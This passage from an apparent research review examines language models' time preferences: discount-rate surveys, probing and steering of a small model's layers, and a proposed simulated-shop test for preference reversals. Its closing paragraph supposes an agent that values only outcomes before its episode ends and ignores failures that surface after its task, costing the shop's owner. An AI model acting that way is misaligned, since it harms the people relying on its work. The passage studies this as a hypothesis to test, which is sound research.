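| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Newer models tended to answer more consistently. Adding a user's name to the prompt made little difference. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in rates. These results are the best evidence so far that some models give coherent answers about time. But the questions concerned a user's money, and most of the rates are close to what an investor might hope to earn, so the models may have been giving ordinary financial advice. When the prompt specified the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested this way followed it in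 at least 94% of choices.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more impatient about the one-month delay than about longer ones, as a hyperbolic agent would be. *EconEvals* suggests that the model may instead have allowed for the trouble of switching to a later payment. A fixed inconvenience of this kind matters most when the gain from waiting is small.

### When the answers follow no curve

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting, with later sums of about $25, $55 or $85. A model that discounts sensibly should choose to wait more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. Most models did not show this pattern, including several that reason step by step before answering.

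Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that an older model, GPT-3.5, seemed to compare the dates of two payments first and consider the amounts only when both payments came at the same time. Its estimated discount rate also depended on the language of the prompt, ranging from 1.72 to 1.95 for languages that mark the future weakly in their grammar and from 1.95 to 2.21 for those that mark it strongly.

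Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models a list of eight questions, such as whether to take 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model was told to return only the number of the first question where it would wait. The researchers converted these numbers into discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, then compared each model's results when prompted to be future-oriented and when prompted to be present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible difference, 0.33. These two models also favored earlier payments in a disaster scenario and later ones when given the role of a finance minister. When prompted to act as an AI, they were future-oriented.

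GPT-4o discounted the future more steeply, rather than less, when the prompt told it to be future-oriented, and its answers to the same question varied widely. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's discounting fit a hyperbola almost perfectly. The difference may come from the sums involved, or from asking for one number instead of a series of separate choices. The hyperbola describes GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question, and we can't assume that it describes a general attitude to time.

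Buchanan and Foster's work on risk suggests that discount curves may be so fragile because researchers build them entirely from indifference points, where small changes in wording have the most effect. Their 12 models ranked investments consistently, but moving an option or adding an obviously worse third one could alter how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This rarely changed the model's choice unless it was close to indifferent.

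Mazeika and colleagues guarded against some of these effects. They swapped the order of the options and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes similarly across seven languages and several wordings. But those checks covered the models' general preferences, not their discount curves.

### Inside one small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to find what determines its choices between sooner and later rewards. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict its choice from the activity in each layer. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time.

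A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested which components affect the model's choices. They ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons and copied one component's activity from one run into the other. The attention component in layer 24, which moves information between tokens, had one of the largest effects on the choice. Four methods located the relevant components between layers 17 and 35. These layers don't only handle time, since probes there could also detect how reliable a chain of reasoning had been, with about 95% accuracy.

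The researchers then tried to change the model's choices by adding a fixed pattern to its activity while it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing the long-term option to 77%. The opposite pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers. The patterns also shifted its open-ended writing between handling urgent problems and planning strategy, but a stronger push made the text worse. The experiment is good evidence that these layers influence what this model writes about time, but it doesn't show that the same change would affect what an agent does over a long task.

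Another of their tests suggests that it might not. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the $20,000 could meet. It chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly depending on which option was listed first. Without a deadline, the order of the options had not changed its preference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

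Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect either. It made the 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

### Stated choices and actions

Hypothetical questions are a reasonable way to measure people's patience, but the evidence for this doesn't carry over to language models. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared hypothetical choices with choices for real money in a laboratory, in the field and online, and found that both showed the same time preferences. Unlike a person, a language model answering a survey question doesn't get to spend the money or have to live through the delay.

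A model may give a hyperbolic answer because people usually do, because it is answering for a typical user, or because of how the question is worded. Developers can also train a model to give particular answers. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to show a chosen level of risk aversion and matched their target closely. A company could probably do the same with patience, and a survey would then show only that the training had worked on survey questions.

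There is some evidence that a model's choices in one format predict its answers in another. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time. But those questions didn't involve delays, and the models named choices without acting on them. An agent repairing a program may never treat a quick fix as a choice between now and later, even if it would recommend patience when asked.

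### Testing for a reversal in action

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that comes closer to detecting a preference reversal. It offers the model the same two rewards twice, once in the near future and once in the distant future, and checks whether the model's choice reverses. The test still compares two stated answers, because the model never reaches the date it planned for.

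A stronger test would have the agent plan a choice in advance, then let it choose again when the date arrives. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for 400 days, working through each day before the next begins. On day 1, it plans whether to sell some stock on day 366 for a profit of 100 or hold it for another 30 days and make 110. Nothing can happen to the stock in the meantime. When day 366 comes, the agent has learned nothing new and can change its plan.

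The experiment can reveal a reversal only if the later profit falls within a certain range. With k = 0.005 per day, a hyperbolic agent on day 1 plans to wait if the later profit is above about 105, but on day 366 it will wait only if the profit is above 115. A profit of 110 would therefore reveal a reversal, but a profit of 130 would not. The experimenters don't know the agent's k in advance, so they would have to try many amounts.

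The experimenters would also need to vary the conditions. An agent that rereads its plan may follow it to be consistent, so in some runs they should remove the plan from its records. They could replace money with something that rarely appears in surveys, such as completed orders, and tell the agent how patient the shop's owner is. They should also change the order and wording of the options. An agent that chose at random would seem to reverse its preference in a quarter of runs, and it would make the opposite switch equally often.

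| What drives the agent's choices | Stated choices | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weights that reset each day | Waits when both payoffs are distant, not when they are near | The same reversal, for money and for orders |
| Human survey patterns | A reversal, mainly for money | No consistent reversal |
| The owner's interests | Depend on the owner's stated patience | Depend on the owner's stated patience |
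| The wording of the question | Change with the order or labels | Switches in both directions, about equally often |
| Full weight until the run ends, then none | Waits at any distance within the run | Keeps to the plan, unless the later payoff comes after the run |

To test the last possibility, the experimenters could end some runs on day 390, before the profit of 110 arrives on day 396. An agent that had learned to value only what happens before its episode ends would take the 100, even if it had always waited in the longer runs, and the shop's owner would lose 10 each time. In real use, the loss could be far larger if the agent ignored a failure that would appear only after it finished its task.
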